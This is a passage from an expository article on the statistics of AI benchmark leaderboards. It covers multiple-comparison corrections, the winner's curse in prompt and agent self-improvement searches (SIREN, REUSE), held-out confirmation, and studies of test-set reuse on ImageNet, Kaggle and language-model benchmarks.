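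The estimate of π0 can still be too high, because the method misses many small differences, as it does for funds. Suppose half of the 200 models are truly better than the baseline by one standard error of the difference, about 1.5 points on a 500-task benchmark, and the other half are worse by the same amount. About 65 models will have p-values above 0.5, so the estimate will be 65%, although no model equals the baseline.

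Very different situations can therefore produce almost the same results.

| True situation | Models with p above 0.5 | Models that look better | Truly better models among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% equal the baseline, and luck is independent | 70 | 25 | 18 |
| All equal the baseline, which is unlucky by 1.3 standard errors | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Half are better and half worse by one standard error, and luck is independent | 65 | 26 | 26 |

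Counting the models that look worse than the baseline helps distinguish some of these cases. There would be almost none if the baseline was unlucky, and about 26 if the field was evenly split. But a truly weak baseline gives the same lopsided result as an unlucky one, so only testing the baseline on fresh tasks can show which it is.

The 28% in the example is an estimate for one set of assumptions. If most models differ slightly from the baseline, the actual false share is lower. If the baseline was unlucky, the false share may be as high as 100%. Barras and colleagues could treat a high estimate of π0 as the cautious answer for funds, but a high estimate does not protect a model buyer from an unlucky baseline.

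With enough tasks, a real advantage becomes statistically significant even if it is too small to matter. Kotawala calculated that 4,628 questions would be enough to resolve the 0.9-point gap between the seventh- and eighth-placed models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. A buyer who would not switch models for less than two points should test for a lead of more than two points by subtracting two from every difference before calculating the p-value. With a standard error of 1.5 points, a model would then need a lead of about 4.5 points to pass a single one-sided test at the 5% level. Benjamini–Hochberg works with these one-sided p-values, but estimating π0 still requires two-sided ones.

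### A leaderboard with 8,911 comparisons

A leaderboard also implies a comparison between every pair of entries. *TACET* (Abuah, 2026) examined the 8,911 pairs formed by 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Tacet is a programming language that requires researchers to declare how their data are grouped before they test a claim. The study used the 468 tasks that at least one submission had solved, since tasks that none solved cannot distinguish between entries.

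Abuah tested every pair in two ways. The ungrouped test treats the tasks as independent and uses only those that exactly one entry solved, as in the coin-toss comparison of models A and B. The grouped test first calculates the difference between the two entries' wins in each of the 12 code repositories. If the entries are equally good, each difference is equally likely to favor either one. The test therefore reverses the signs of the 12 differences in all 4,096 possible combinations and counts how often the total is at least as lopsided as the real one.

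| Correction at the 5% level | Pairs that differ, tasks treated as independent | Pairs that differ, tasks grouped by repository |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7,835 | 6,987 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 7,808 | 6,813 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 7,361 | 2,038 |
| Holm | 6,616 | 0 |
| Bonferroni | 6,467 | 0 |

The two zeros do not mean that all the entries are equally good, because no pair could have passed Bonferroni with only 12 repositories. Even if one entry beats another in all 12, two of the 4,096 combinations are as lopsided, so the p-value is 2/4,096, or about 0.0005. Bonferroni requires a p-value of at most 0.05/8,911, or about 0.000006, which even a perfect record could not reach with fewer than 19 repositories. Benjamini–Hochberg avoids this problem because its limit rises with the number of findings, reaching 0.038 with 6,813 findings.

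To check the error rates, Abuah simulated 2,000 leaderboards, each with six systems and 12 groups of tasks. The systems were equally good overall, but each was randomly better at some groups than others. The table shows how often an analysis produced at least one false difference among the 15 pairs of systems.

| Correction at the 5% level | False claim, tasks treated as independent | False claim, tasks grouped |
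|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 33% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 68% | 1.8% |
| Bonferroni | 66% | 1.6% |

Only the grouped tests with a correction kept the error rate below 5%. The Bonferroni correction could not do this for the ungrouped tests, because it adjusts for the number of p-values but works only if each one is valid.

As with the subjects in MMLU-Pro, the grouped counts suit a buyer whose code comes from other repositories, while the ungrouped counts suit a buyer whose work has the same mix as the benchmark. For buyers with other code, requiring a guarantee that holds under any correlation lowers the count from 6,813 to 2,038. Benjamini–Hochberg has no such guarantee for these overlapping pairs. Its low error rate in the simulation suggests that 2,038 is too cautious, but the simulation involved only six systems.

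Corrections matter less when the differences are large. Abuah also reanalyzed data on whether asking a model to reason step by step changes its results on 26 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tests. Without a correction, 21 tasks showed a significant difference at the 5% level. Of these, 19 remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction and 15 after the Bonferroni correction.

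### Why neighboring ranks are harder to separate

Most of the 8,911 pairs differ clearly, but only two of the 133 pairs of neighboring entries reached the 5% level, even without a correction. These results are consistent because sorting puts the entries with the most similar scores next to each other, and neighbors make up only 1.5% of all pairs.

Suppose that 134 models are spaced half a point apart and the benchmark can separate models that differ by at least four points. It cannot separate models that are seven or fewer places apart. There are 910 such pairs, about 10% of the total, so the benchmark can separate the other 90%.

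Correcting for multiple comparisons also leaves fewer significant differences in real results. In Kotawala's 40 comparisons of open models, a Bonferroni correction multiplies the number of tasks needed by 2.11 and raises the number of unresolved gaps from 11 to 14, only one of which is larger than five points. Mandujano Reyes compared six models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions and found that five of the 15 pairs differed at the 5% level. Three remained significant after a Bonferroni or Holm correction. A gap had to reach about 3.8 points to remain significant, but models adjacent in the ranking were at most 1.6 points apart.

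The nearest-rival claims in Yang and Chen's audit were of this difficult kind, and nearly all of them failed. A high share of real differences across a whole board is therefore weak evidence that the top-ranked model is really the best. It mainly shows that the board contains both strong and weak models, which helps a buyer rule out the weak ones.

The order of testing can matter for the same reason. Tacet gives each analysis an error budget. Every claim tested uses part of the budget, and a successful claim restores some of it. When Abuah tested the grouped SWE-bench results in the order a reader sees them, the analysis began with close pairs at the top, and after five failures the budget was too small for any later claim to pass. In random order, the analysis usually reached some widely separated pairs early enough to restore some of the budget, and a median of 28 claims succeeded.

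## Choosing among prompts and agent variants on a reused benchmark

The corrections in the previous sections mostly assume that the list of candidates was complete before anyone saw a score. Developers of prompts and agents rarely fix the list in advance. They rewrite a prompt after each score, or let software do this hundreds of times. When each result guides the next try, luck can mislead them in two further ways.

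The number of tries in a search's log can understate how much its results need correcting for luck. Suppose a search proposes eight candidates per round and keeps at most one. After ten rounds, its log shows 80 tries. But each round has nine possible outcomes (keeping one of the eight, or none), and each outcome can lead to different candidates in later rounds. With different luck, the search could have tested any of about 3.5 billion candidates, so a correction for 80 tries may be too weak.

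Later candidates also depend on earlier luck, because they are rewrites of a prompt that may have won by happening to suit the benchmark's tasks. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* that standard statistical tests assume candidates were chosen independently of the evaluation tasks. Fresh tasks in every round would restore that independence, but few developers have enough.

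### The winning prompt and the search that found it

Suppose a developer runs the same search three times and gets prompts with true scores of 70%, 74% and 78%. The 78% prompt scores 80% on the benchmark, and the developer publishes that score. It is two points too high for a customer who will use that prompt, but six points too high as a forecast of what the search would deliver next time, because the search's results average 74%.

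Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* that evaluations of tuned systems should estimate this average, which is the score that whatever the whole search returns can be expected to get on new tasks. A researcher who claims that one search method beats another needs this average, and so does a company that will repeat the search for every new model. Someone buying one finished prompt needs that prompt's true score instead.

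Their protocol, SIREN (Selection-aware Inference for Repeated-split Evaluation), starts after a search has ended:

1. Freeze the shortlist of prompts that the search kept, and take a set of tasks that the search never used.
2. Split these tasks at random into two halves.
3. Score every prompt on one half and turn the scores into weights that add up to one. A prompt with score s gets a weight proportional to exp(s/τ). The smaller τ is, the more the weights favor the best scorer.
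4. Score every prompt on the other half and take the weighted average.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.
6. Calculate how much each task affected the final estimate, both through the scores and through the weights. Multiply these effects by random numbers 2,000 times to see how much the estimate would vary with other tasks. This is a form of bootstrap, and it gives the confidence interval.

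SIREN weights prompts using one half of the tasks and scores them on the other half, so luck that raises a prompt's weight does not also raise its score. Zhang and colleagues checked this by simulating 50 equally good candidates on 500 tasks. The best score was 4.3 points too high on average, and its ordinary 95% interval contained the true value only 49% of the time. SIREN's intervals contained the true value 94–95% of the time.

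### Eleven models on MMLU-Pro

Zhang and colleagues then tuned prompts for eleven open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro. They used four search budgets and two search methods, random search and DSPy (a framework that includes prompt optimizers). The table compares SIREN with reporting the best score on the evaluation tasks. A verdict is correct if it matches whether tuning beat the model's default prompt.

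| Subject and search method | Best score: average error (points) | Best score: correct verdicts out of 44 | SIREN: average error (points) | SIREN: correct verdicts out of 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | 21 | −0.01 | 42 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | 33 | −0.05 | 43 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | 15 | +0.08 | 42 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | 40 | −0.20 | 40 |

Measuring these errors against SIREN's own target, the score of the weighted mix of prompts, favors SIREN. The experiments set τ to 1 and used scores between 0 and 1, so a prompt that scored 30% got only 1.1 times the weight of one that scored 20%. The target was therefore close to the plain average of the shortlist, so much of the 3.06 points may be the real gap between the best prompt and an average one.

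For example, in mathematics, with the smallest random-search budget, the model InternLM scored 24.5% with its default prompt and 25.9% with the best tuned one, while SIREN's target was 20.1%. The comparison counts the verdict based on the best score as wrong, although a developer who deployed the best prompt might have lost nothing.

An appendix judges each method against its own target. Across all 176 combinations, the best score was only 0.22 points too high on average and SIREN's estimate was 0.05 points too low, and each gave 165 correct verdicts. Choosing a prompt on one half of the tasks and scoring it on the other, without repeating the split, gave only 126 correct verdicts, because a score from half the tasks is noisier. But this test redraws tasks from the observed results as if those results were the truth. It doesn't count luck already in them as error, so 0.22 points probably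 understates the winner's curse.

The simulation is thus better evidence than the verdict counts that SIREN removes luck. A developer who will deploy only the top prompt should use a much smaller τ, or score that prompt on tasks not used to choose it. With τ = 0.01, a prompt that leads another by one point gets 2.7 times its weight.

SIREN also treats the completed search as fixed, so only repeating the search can show how much another run would differ. Zhang and colleagues ran one search 20 times on law questions with the model Qwen3-8B, each time holding some tasks out. The returned prompts averaged 32.4% on the held-out tasks, and SIREN's estimates averaged 32.7%. A second experiment gave similar averages but was too small to show that they agree to within a point.

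### Why an accepted change looks better than it is

An agent that improves itself repeats this choice many times. In Hu and Tang's experiments, a model reads its current instruction and four tasks it failed, then writes four new versions. The best one replaces the current version if it scores higher on a set of selection tasks. The measured gain of each new version is:

measured gain = true gain + error from the current version's luck + error from the new version's luck

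On fresh tasks, both errors average zero for a version chosen in advance. Picking the best of four raises the average error, as in the first section. Accepting a version only if it shows a gain raises the average further, and would raise it even if there were only one candidate.

Suppose a change really lowers the true score by five points, and the measured gain has a standard error of five points. This is about what 64 tasks give if the two versions get different results on 16% of them. With Z as a standard normal draw:

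measured gain = −5 + 5 × Z

The change looks like an improvement when Z is above 1, which happens 16% of the time. In those cases, Z averages φ(1)/(1 − Φ(1)) = 0.242/0.159 = 1.53, where φ is the height of the bell curve. The accepted change therefore appears to raise the score by 2.6 points on average when it actually lowers the true score by five, an overstatement of 7.6 points.

With four such changes per round, the chance of accepting one is 50% if their errors are independent, and about 37% if half of each error's variance comes from the current version's luck, roughly the share Hu and Tang measured. With fresh tasks in every round, the true score would fall by almost two points per round on average, while the log showed only gains.

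Proposed changes often make performance worse. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4–39% of later versions were real improvements, depending on the model and task.

Reusing the same tasks can limit the damage from choosing a version that won by luck. That version has an inflated score, which its successors must beat on the same tasks. This effect, which Hu and Tang call lock-in, may block harmful changes, but it can also block small real improvements. In one exploratory comparison with three runs each, drawing new tasks every round raised the number of accepted changes from 16 to 33 and reduced the final gain from 21.3 points to 14.4.

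The score that guides a search is a poor measure of its progress. In a preregistered study, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out tasks by 13 to 20 points when the search used 16 tasks for selection, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256. On Banking77, a test of sorting bank customers' messages by topic, the reported gain from searches with 16 tasks was 12.5 points, but held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

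Established tools have the same problem. Hu and Tang started the prompt optimizer GEPA from a program it had already tuned and gave it 16 validation tasks. Its validation scores rose by 25 points on both Banking77 and TREC, a question-classification test, but the real gains were 4.1 and 1.6 points.

### Do stricter acceptance rules help?

If most proposals are harmful, a small measured gain is weak evidence of a real one. For a single candidate whose true effect and error both follow bell curves, the gain at which a change becomes worth accepting is:

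required gain = −μ × e²/s²

μ is the average true effect of the proposals, s is the standard deviation of their true effects, and e is the standard error of the measured gain. In a pilot with a small Qwen model on TREC, μ was −9.4 points and s was 7.1 points for later proposals. Suppose the two versions get different results on 16% of tasks. With 16 tasks, e is 10 points and a change must gain about 18.7 points, which means getting three more tasks right. With 256 tasks, e is 2.5 points and a gain of about 1.2 points is enough.

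Hu and Tang compared three stricter rules with greedy acceptance, which keeps any apparent improvement. With 16 selection tasks, none raised the final held-out gain overall:

- A rule based on this calculation, extended to several candidates, ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance (95% interval −4.3 to +0.1).
- Choosing a candidate on half the tasks and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points below, with a standard error of 1.2.
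- A significance test at the 5% level ended 7.4 and 12.3 points below for two models on TREC. With so few tasks, a change needed at least five wins and no losses to pass, and the test accepted only three changes in 16 runs.

The first of these rules beat greedy acceptance by 0.77 points per decision on isolated decisions with fresh tasks, but that advantage disappeared over whole runs with reused tasks. Using more selection tasks worked better in some settings. Going from 16 to 256 tasks raised the held-out gain on TREC from 13.7 to 24.2 points for a small model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for a larger one. It made no clear difference on school mathematics problems, or for GEPA, which could try about ten times as many candidates on the same budget with the smaller set.

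### Limiting what the search learns

A developer may also need to know that each accepted change is a real improvement, for example because every change adds cost or risk. Sun and colleagues designed REUSE for this purpose. The search can use separate development tasks freely, but REUSE tells it only which candidate, if any, was accepted on the evaluation tasks, without scores or a list of failed tasks.

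This restriction makes the possible candidates countable. If the search has accepted p changes before round t, with K candidates per round, there are C(t − 1, p) × K^p possible histories, where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p rounds with an acceptance. REUSE divides a total error risk of 5% among all the comparisons that could arise:

allowance = 0.05/(t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1))

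Half of each allowance goes to a paired test and half to a lower limit on the size of the gain. The paired test uses only the tasks on which the two versions differ, like the coin-toss comparison in an earlier section. Over the whole search, the chance of accepting any change that is not an improvement is at most 5%.

With eight candidates per round, the allowance is 0.0016 in the first round. In the earlier example, model A won 35 of the 60 tasks on which the two models differed. To pass this test, it would have needed to win 43. By round 50, after three accepted changes, the allowance has fallen to about 10⁻¹⁴. The smallest gain that the test can reliably detect is roughly:

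detectable gain = √(2 × d × ln(2/allowance)/n)

With n = 2,000 tasks and versions that differ on d = 10% of them, this rises from 2.7 points in the first round to 5.7 in round 50.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a program that predicts forest types from map data. A Qwen model proposed up to eight changes per round for 200 rounds, and they checked each accepted change on 50,000 held-out examples. The table covers 30 runs for each combination of rule and evaluation-set size.

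| Acceptance rule | False acceptances in 30 runs (2,000 examples) | Accepted changes per run (2,000 examples) | True gain with 2,000 examples (points) | True gain with 10,000 examples (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best candidate if it scores higher | 75 | 13.0 | 7.04 | 7.19 |
| Test each candidate at the 5% level | 4 | 6.4 | 6.45 | 7.23 |
| Divide the 5% equally among 1,600 comparisons | 0 | 1.3 | 2.35 | 6.90 |
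| REUSE | 0 | 3.2 | 7.02 | 7.19 |

Greedy acceptance is the simplest rule, and 19% of the changes it accepted were false, yet its final program was as good as REUSE's. Hu and Tang's experiments also found greedy acceptance hard to beat on the final result. The advantage of REUSE is that a developer can trust each accepted change.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the error allowance, because only REUSE hid the evaluation scores from the search and only REUSE screened drafts on the 20,000 development examples before submitting them. The screening may explain how it gained so much with so few accepted changes. The comparison also covered only one task, which had far more evaluation data than most agent benchmarks.

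### A bar that moves with the search

*Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026) uses a different rule in searches for trading strategies. The deflated Sharpe ratio normally corrects the winner's result after a search has ended. Gençay instead recalculates its threshold after every try and accepts a strategy only if it clears the current threshold.

This bar is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios so far times the expected maximum for N tries, and adding mediocre candidates can lower it. A try with exactly the average Sharpe ratio reduces the standard deviation by a fraction of about 1/(2N), but raises the expected maximum by a fraction of only about 1/(2N × ln N). Adding 30 exactly average tries to an initial 30 reduces the standard deviation by 30% and raises the expected maximum by 13%, so the bar drops by 21% and a strategy that failed earlier might now pass.

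Gençay tested this by adding 30 mediocre near-copies to the records of 12 real searches, which lowered the bar by a median of 0.18 in annual Sharpe ratio. Setting a minimum for the standard deviation reduced the drop to 0.05, and never allowing the bar to fall prevented it.

There is little evidence that language models exploit this weakness on their own. When GPT-4.1 could see a bar that could fall, 69% of its candidates were near-copies of earlier ones, compared with 65% when it could not see the bar and 64% when the visible bar could never fall. Each figure is the median of only three searches.

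Correcting for similar tries can make the problem worse. In Gençay's searches, 100 strategies amounted to only six to eight independent ones. A bar based on that smaller number would be fairer, but adding near-copies would then lower both parts of the formula. Gençay therefore uses the full count during the search and reports the effective number afterwards. On a benchmark, a developer can avoid this weakness by basing the bar on the paired standard error from task results, which does not shrink when mediocre candidates are added.

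No strategy qualified in 36 of the 37 searches that used the bar, while all 16 searches without it selected one. On later market data, the 95% interval for every selected strategy included zero. The bar usually prevented searches from reporting unproven winners, but the intervals were wide enough that the selected strategies could still have had moderate skill. Gençay included no strategy known to work, so the study does not measure how many good strategies the bar would reject.

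Using the bar to decide when to stop searching can also save money. When searches stopped after the bar had stayed at or above the best result for three tries in a row, they ended after eight or nine tries instead of about 100.

### Deciding whether to keep a change

A developer can combine these findings in the following procedure:

1. Divide the tasks into three sets before the search begins, keeping related tasks together. The search may study the development tasks freely. Decision tasks serve only to accept or reject changes, and report tasks stay unused until the end.
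2. Write down the acceptance rule and the maximum number of rounds, and log every try.
3. Improve each candidate on the development tasks, and submit it only if it beats the current version there. Small gains are easier to detect when one candidate combines several of them.
4. Compare the candidate with the current version task by task on the decision tasks. Tell the search only whether the candidate was accepted.
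5. Match the rule to the cost of a mistake. If changes are cheap to undo and only the final version matters, accept any candidate that scores higher, and use at least a few hundred decision tasks if possible. If every change must be a real improvement, use a test such as REUSE that covers the whole search. In both cases, keep the current version after a tie.
6. Stop when the smallest detectable gain is larger than any gain the search is likely to find, or collect new decision tasks.
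7. Score the starting version and the final version once on the report tasks, and publish the difference with its paired standard error.

For loops with 16 selection tasks, Hu and Tang found that the last step, scoring both versions on 64 unused tasks, took a tenth of the resources used by the search. It removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. Measuring a gain of a few points takes several hundred tasks. With 600 report tasks and versions whose results differ on 16% of them, the standard error is 1.6 points. If a disappointing result leads the developer to resume the search, those tasks have influenced the search, and the next report needs new ones.

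## Checking whether a lead holds on fresh tasks

The corrections so far estimate how lucky a winner probably was from the same results that made it win. Fresh tasks allow a direct check, much as fund researchers follow a fund's returns after they have chosen it. The procedure is as follows:

1. Fix the choice. Write down the winning model, its version, prompt and settings, and the rivals to compare it with.
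2. Collect tasks that played no part in building, tuning or choosing any of these models.
3. Run the winner and the rivals on all the fresh tasks, with the same settings and number of runs.
4. Calculate the winner's lead from the fresh results alone, with its paired standard error.
5. Compare the new lead with the old one.

If an evaluator then switches to the model that did best on the fresh tasks, that model's fresh score is again slightly too high, because it was used to choose the model. With two equally good candidates, 500 tasks and an error correlation of 0.7, the score is about 0.6 points too high.

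The rivals should include some models from the middle of the board, because the runner-up was probably lucky too. In the example of 20 equal models with the same correlation, the first-place score is 2.0 points too high on average and the second-place score is 1.5 points too high. The gap between them therefore shrinks by an average of only half a point on fresh tasks, so comparing the leader with the runner-up alone would miss most of the leader's luck.

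### Dividing a limited set of tasks

An evaluator who can't get new tasks can hold some back to confirm the choice. Holding back more tasks makes the confirmation more precise but the choice a little worse. The table shows both effects for 500 tasks and 20 models whose true scores average 75% with a standard deviation of two points, again with an error correlation of 0.7.

| Tasks for choosing | Tasks for confirming | Average shortfall of the chosen model from the best one (points) | 95% margin on its lead over one rival (points) |
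|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 0.4 | No check |
| 400 | 100 | 0.5 | ±6.6 |
| 250 | 250 | 0.7 | ±4.2 |
| 100 | 400 | 1.3 | ±3.3 |

Holding back 100 tasks hardly worsens the choice of model, but 100 tasks can confirm only a very large lead. Even holding back half the tasks leaves a margin of error of more than four points. A buyer who only needs to pick a model should choose on all 500 tasks and shrink the winner's score. Someone who wants to publish a lead of a few points needs more tasks, but only the winner and a few rivals have to take them. Testing three models on 1,000 fresh tasks takes 3,000 runs, compared with 10,000 for the original leaderboard, and reduces the margin of error to about two points.

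*MS MARCO* (2021), which analyzes a leaderboard for search systems, shows how a small confirmation set makes a check less reliable. The public ranking used 5,793 queries and the private check only 45, so the check was about 11 times as noisy. The public leader's expected rank on the private queries was third or fourth, depending on the measure, but its possible ranks were so spread out that this is weak evidence against it.

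A random split puts the same kind of task in both parts, so they can differ in difficulty only by chance. A benchmark that will stay in use also needs spare tasks. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai legal questions, has a public validation set, a hidden test set that determines the ranking, and a reserve of 672 tasks that will replace the hidden set if it leaks.

### Reading a drop

Suppose the leader of the 20 models scored 80% on the 500 old tasks and the other 19 averaged 75%. On 500 new tasks, the leader scores 67% and the others average 69%. The leader's score has fallen by 13 points, and this drop has three parts.

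| Part of the drop | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Harder tasks | The other models fell from 75% to 69% | 6.0 |
| Luck in the old score | 22% of the leader's old five-point distance from the field | 1.1 |
| Unexplained | 13 − 6.0 − 1.1 | 5.9 |

The 22% comes from the shrinkage formula. The true variance is 4 and the individual luck variance is 1.1, so luck accounts for 1.1/5.1 of a model's distance from the field's average. An evaluator with task-level results could instead use Xu and colleagues' bootstrap for this step.

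Allowing for harder tasks and ordinary luck, the leader should have scored about 72.9%. This prediction has a typical error of 1.5 points, which includes the uncertainty in the leader's true score and the noise in the new test, so anything from 70% to 76% would have been unremarkable. Its actual score of 67% is about four typical errors below the prediction, which suggests leaked questions or tuning to the old test.

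You can't tell from the drop alone which of the two happened. The drop may also have a more innocent cause, such as new tasks of a kind the leader handles badly. And if the old questions had leaked to every model, all the scores would have fallen together, just as they would if the new tasks were harder.

Comparing models with people can reveal a leak that affects the whole field. *MathArena* (2025) did this with the AIME, the American school mathematics competition, whose 2024 problems were online before many models were trained. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 contest than human results on the 2024 and 2025 contests would suggest, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. Each contest has only 30 problems, so luck can easily shift the difference between two scores by 13 points. The 40-point excess is therefore much stronger evidence of leakage than the smaller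 excesses. New contests aren't always entirely fresh, since *MathArena* found similar versions of eight of the 2025 AIME problems online.

### New tests for old image classifiers

The best-known study of this kind tested programs that recognize objects in photographs. By 2019, researchers had been comparing such programs on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost ten years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They took the images from the original sources and followed the original labeling instructions as closely as they could.

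Scores fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by roughly 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed.

| Test | Model | Old score | New score | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1% | 93.0% | 6 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-15 | 93.0% | 84.9% | 27 | 27 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
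| ImageNet | NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The best models lost the least accuracy on the new images. This is evidence against years of tuning having inflated the scores, because the newest models should then have lost the most, as their developers had the most earlier results to learn from. Each point of difference between models on the old test became about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet ones. For example, PyramidNet's lead over VGG-15 grew from 5.4 points to 10.6.

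With 10,000 images, chance could move a score by only about one point, so Recht and colleagues checked whether the new images were harder. Paid workers had picked out the images that showed a given object, and the team built three ImageNet versions that differed in how often workers had picked each image. Average scores were 11.8 points below the old ones on the version closest to the original, 3.2 below on the second, and 2.1 above on the version with the most frequently picked images. Small changes in how people select images can therefore explain the whole drop. The study could not rule out that tuning had contributed the same number of points to every model's drop.

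Subtracting the same number of points from every model, as in the worked example, is only an approximation, because harder tasks can widen the gaps between models. With enough models, it is better to plot new scores against old ones, fit a line to the scores of the leader's rivals, and check whether the leader falls below it.

First place held up less well than the rest of the ranking. PNASNet led NASNet-A by 0.4 points on the original ImageNet test, but their scores on the new test were the same to one decimal place.

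### Public and hidden scores on Kaggle

Kaggle's machine learning competitions have a confirmation set from the start. Kaggle usually splits the test data at random into a public and a private part. Contestants see their public scores during the competition, and the private scores decide the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions.

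In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was mostly within two points and about as often negative as positive. Five had larger differences, which the researchers attributed to a nonrandom split or very little independent data. One had only 90 public examples, and another had brain recordings from just seven people.

An average over all entries could hide inflated scores at the top, so Roelofs and colleagues also examined the best tenth of public entries. They looked at the four largest accuracy competitions, which had up to 35,247 submissions. Public and private scores agreed closely in two of them and differed by about one point in the other two, one of which had higher private scores. In most of these competitions, the gaps between the two scores were larger than chance predicted, especially among the top entries, so some tuning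 to the public part of the test set had probably occurred, but it had little effect. To protect against such tuning, they suggest a reasonable minimum of 10,000 test examples, far more than most agent benchmarks have.

The study measured scores instead of ranks because hundreds of nearly equal entries can change places without any tuning. Ranks at the top do change. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a competition to detect the Higgs boson in which the public leader had adjusted settings semi-automatically to raise its public score and finished eighth in the final ranking. Resampling showed that the winner's position was secure but that second and third place could have been reversed.

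Large gains tend to hold up better on fresh tasks than small ones. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) reports on one competition entry developed with a public test of 103 images. Only changes that moved the score by more than about 0.01 tended to hold on the private images.

Luck, as well as tuning, can reverse the order of submissions between a contest's public and private scores. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes one entrant's key submissions to a Kaggle contest. The one with the best public score fell from 85.6% to 83.2% in private, while one from the middle of the public order scored 86.0% in private. The paper calls this overfitting, but luck could also explain it, because the public part had only a few hundred examples, and with 300 examples the standard error is about two points.

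### Why a reused test set wears out slowly

The winners of these contests have less inflated scores than we might expect after so many tries. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation, which is that the models are so similar that luck mostly raises or lowers their scores together. Across 66 ImageNet models, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been 62%.

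A standard calculation that ignores similarity between models shows that researchers could test about 257,000 models on ImageNet's 50,000 test images and still have a 95% chance that every score was within one percentage point of its true value. Accounting for similarity raised that number about fourfold. The calculation applies to models chosen without looking at earlier results. Automated searches do use earlier results, but the models they produced were even more alike. On CIFAR-10, the 20 best models from one such search agreed on 97.6% of images.

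If two models each have the average accuracy of 75.6% and agree on 85% of images, their errors have a correlation of 0.59. With that correlation, the first section's formula implies that the best of 1,000 equally good models would score 0.4 points too high on 50,000 images and 4.0 points too high on a benchmark with 500 tasks. The models' similarity reduces the overestimate in both cases, but ImageNet's stability owes even more to its size, an advantage that smaller language model benchmarks don't have.

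In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) directly measured the harm from tuning on test data. They trained 36,000 models, tried 30 settings at a time, and picked the best setting using separate validation data or the test data. On CIFAR-10, picking on the test data raised scores by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, and in nearly half the runs both methods picked the same setting. When they scored the chosen models on the new CIFAR-10 images of Recht and colleagues, this small advantage disappeared.

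The order of the models also stayed the same, but only because every model received the same treatment. On MRPC, a small test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, tuning on the test data added 1.0 to 1.6 points. With honest tuning, the leader scored 86.2% and the second-placed model scored 86.0%. Tuning on the test data raised the second-placed model's score to 87.1%, so it could have taken first place if its developer alone had done this. The search tried settings at random, so it gives little guidance on searches that use earlier results to choose the next settings.

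### Do language models keep their ranks?

Recent benchmarks for language models show the same stability across the whole leaderboard. *GreekMMLU* (2026), a Greek knowledge test, and *GIM* (2026), whose tasks combine several kinds of reasoning, compare each model's results on public and private questions. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, compares a ranking based on public data with one that also includes internal data. *Still Fresh?* (2026) tests search models on collections of technical documents from 2024 and 2025.

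| Benchmark | What it compares | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *GreekMMLU* | Average scores on public and private questions | Correlation above 0.99 |
| *GIM* | Estimated ability on public and private tasks, 47 model configurations | Correlation about 0.97 |
| *MÖVE* | Public-data ranking and full ranking | Rank correlation 0.91 for summaries, 0.88 for questions |
| *Still Fresh?* | Rankings on 2024 and 2025 collections | Kendall's τ from 0.69 to 0.98, depending on the measure |

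Kendall's τ compares how two rankings order each pair of models. A value of 0.69 means about 15% of pairs changed order, and 0.98 means about 1% did. The rankings in MÖVE agree partly because the full ranking includes the public data. The overall order also largely held in *MMBench-Live* (2026), which renews a test for models that read images, and in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), which rewords existing questions.

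Such results are hard to reconcile with the view that leaderboards are mostly noise. But a high correlation across a whole board is compatible with a very uncertain top. With two separate sets of 500 tasks, an average score of 75% and an error correlation of 0.7, the expected correlation between models' scores on the two sets depends on how much the models differ:

| Standard deviation of true scores (points) | Expected correlation between the two sets |
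|---|---|
| 12 (a whole board) | 0.99 |
| 2 (close contenders) | 0.78 |
| 1 (very close contenders) | 0.47 |

MÖVE's results fit this pattern. In its question-answering test, models moved an average of 4.2 places when the ranking used only public data, and about 41% moved five or more places. The higher-ranked models moved the most.

### Agents and drops in score

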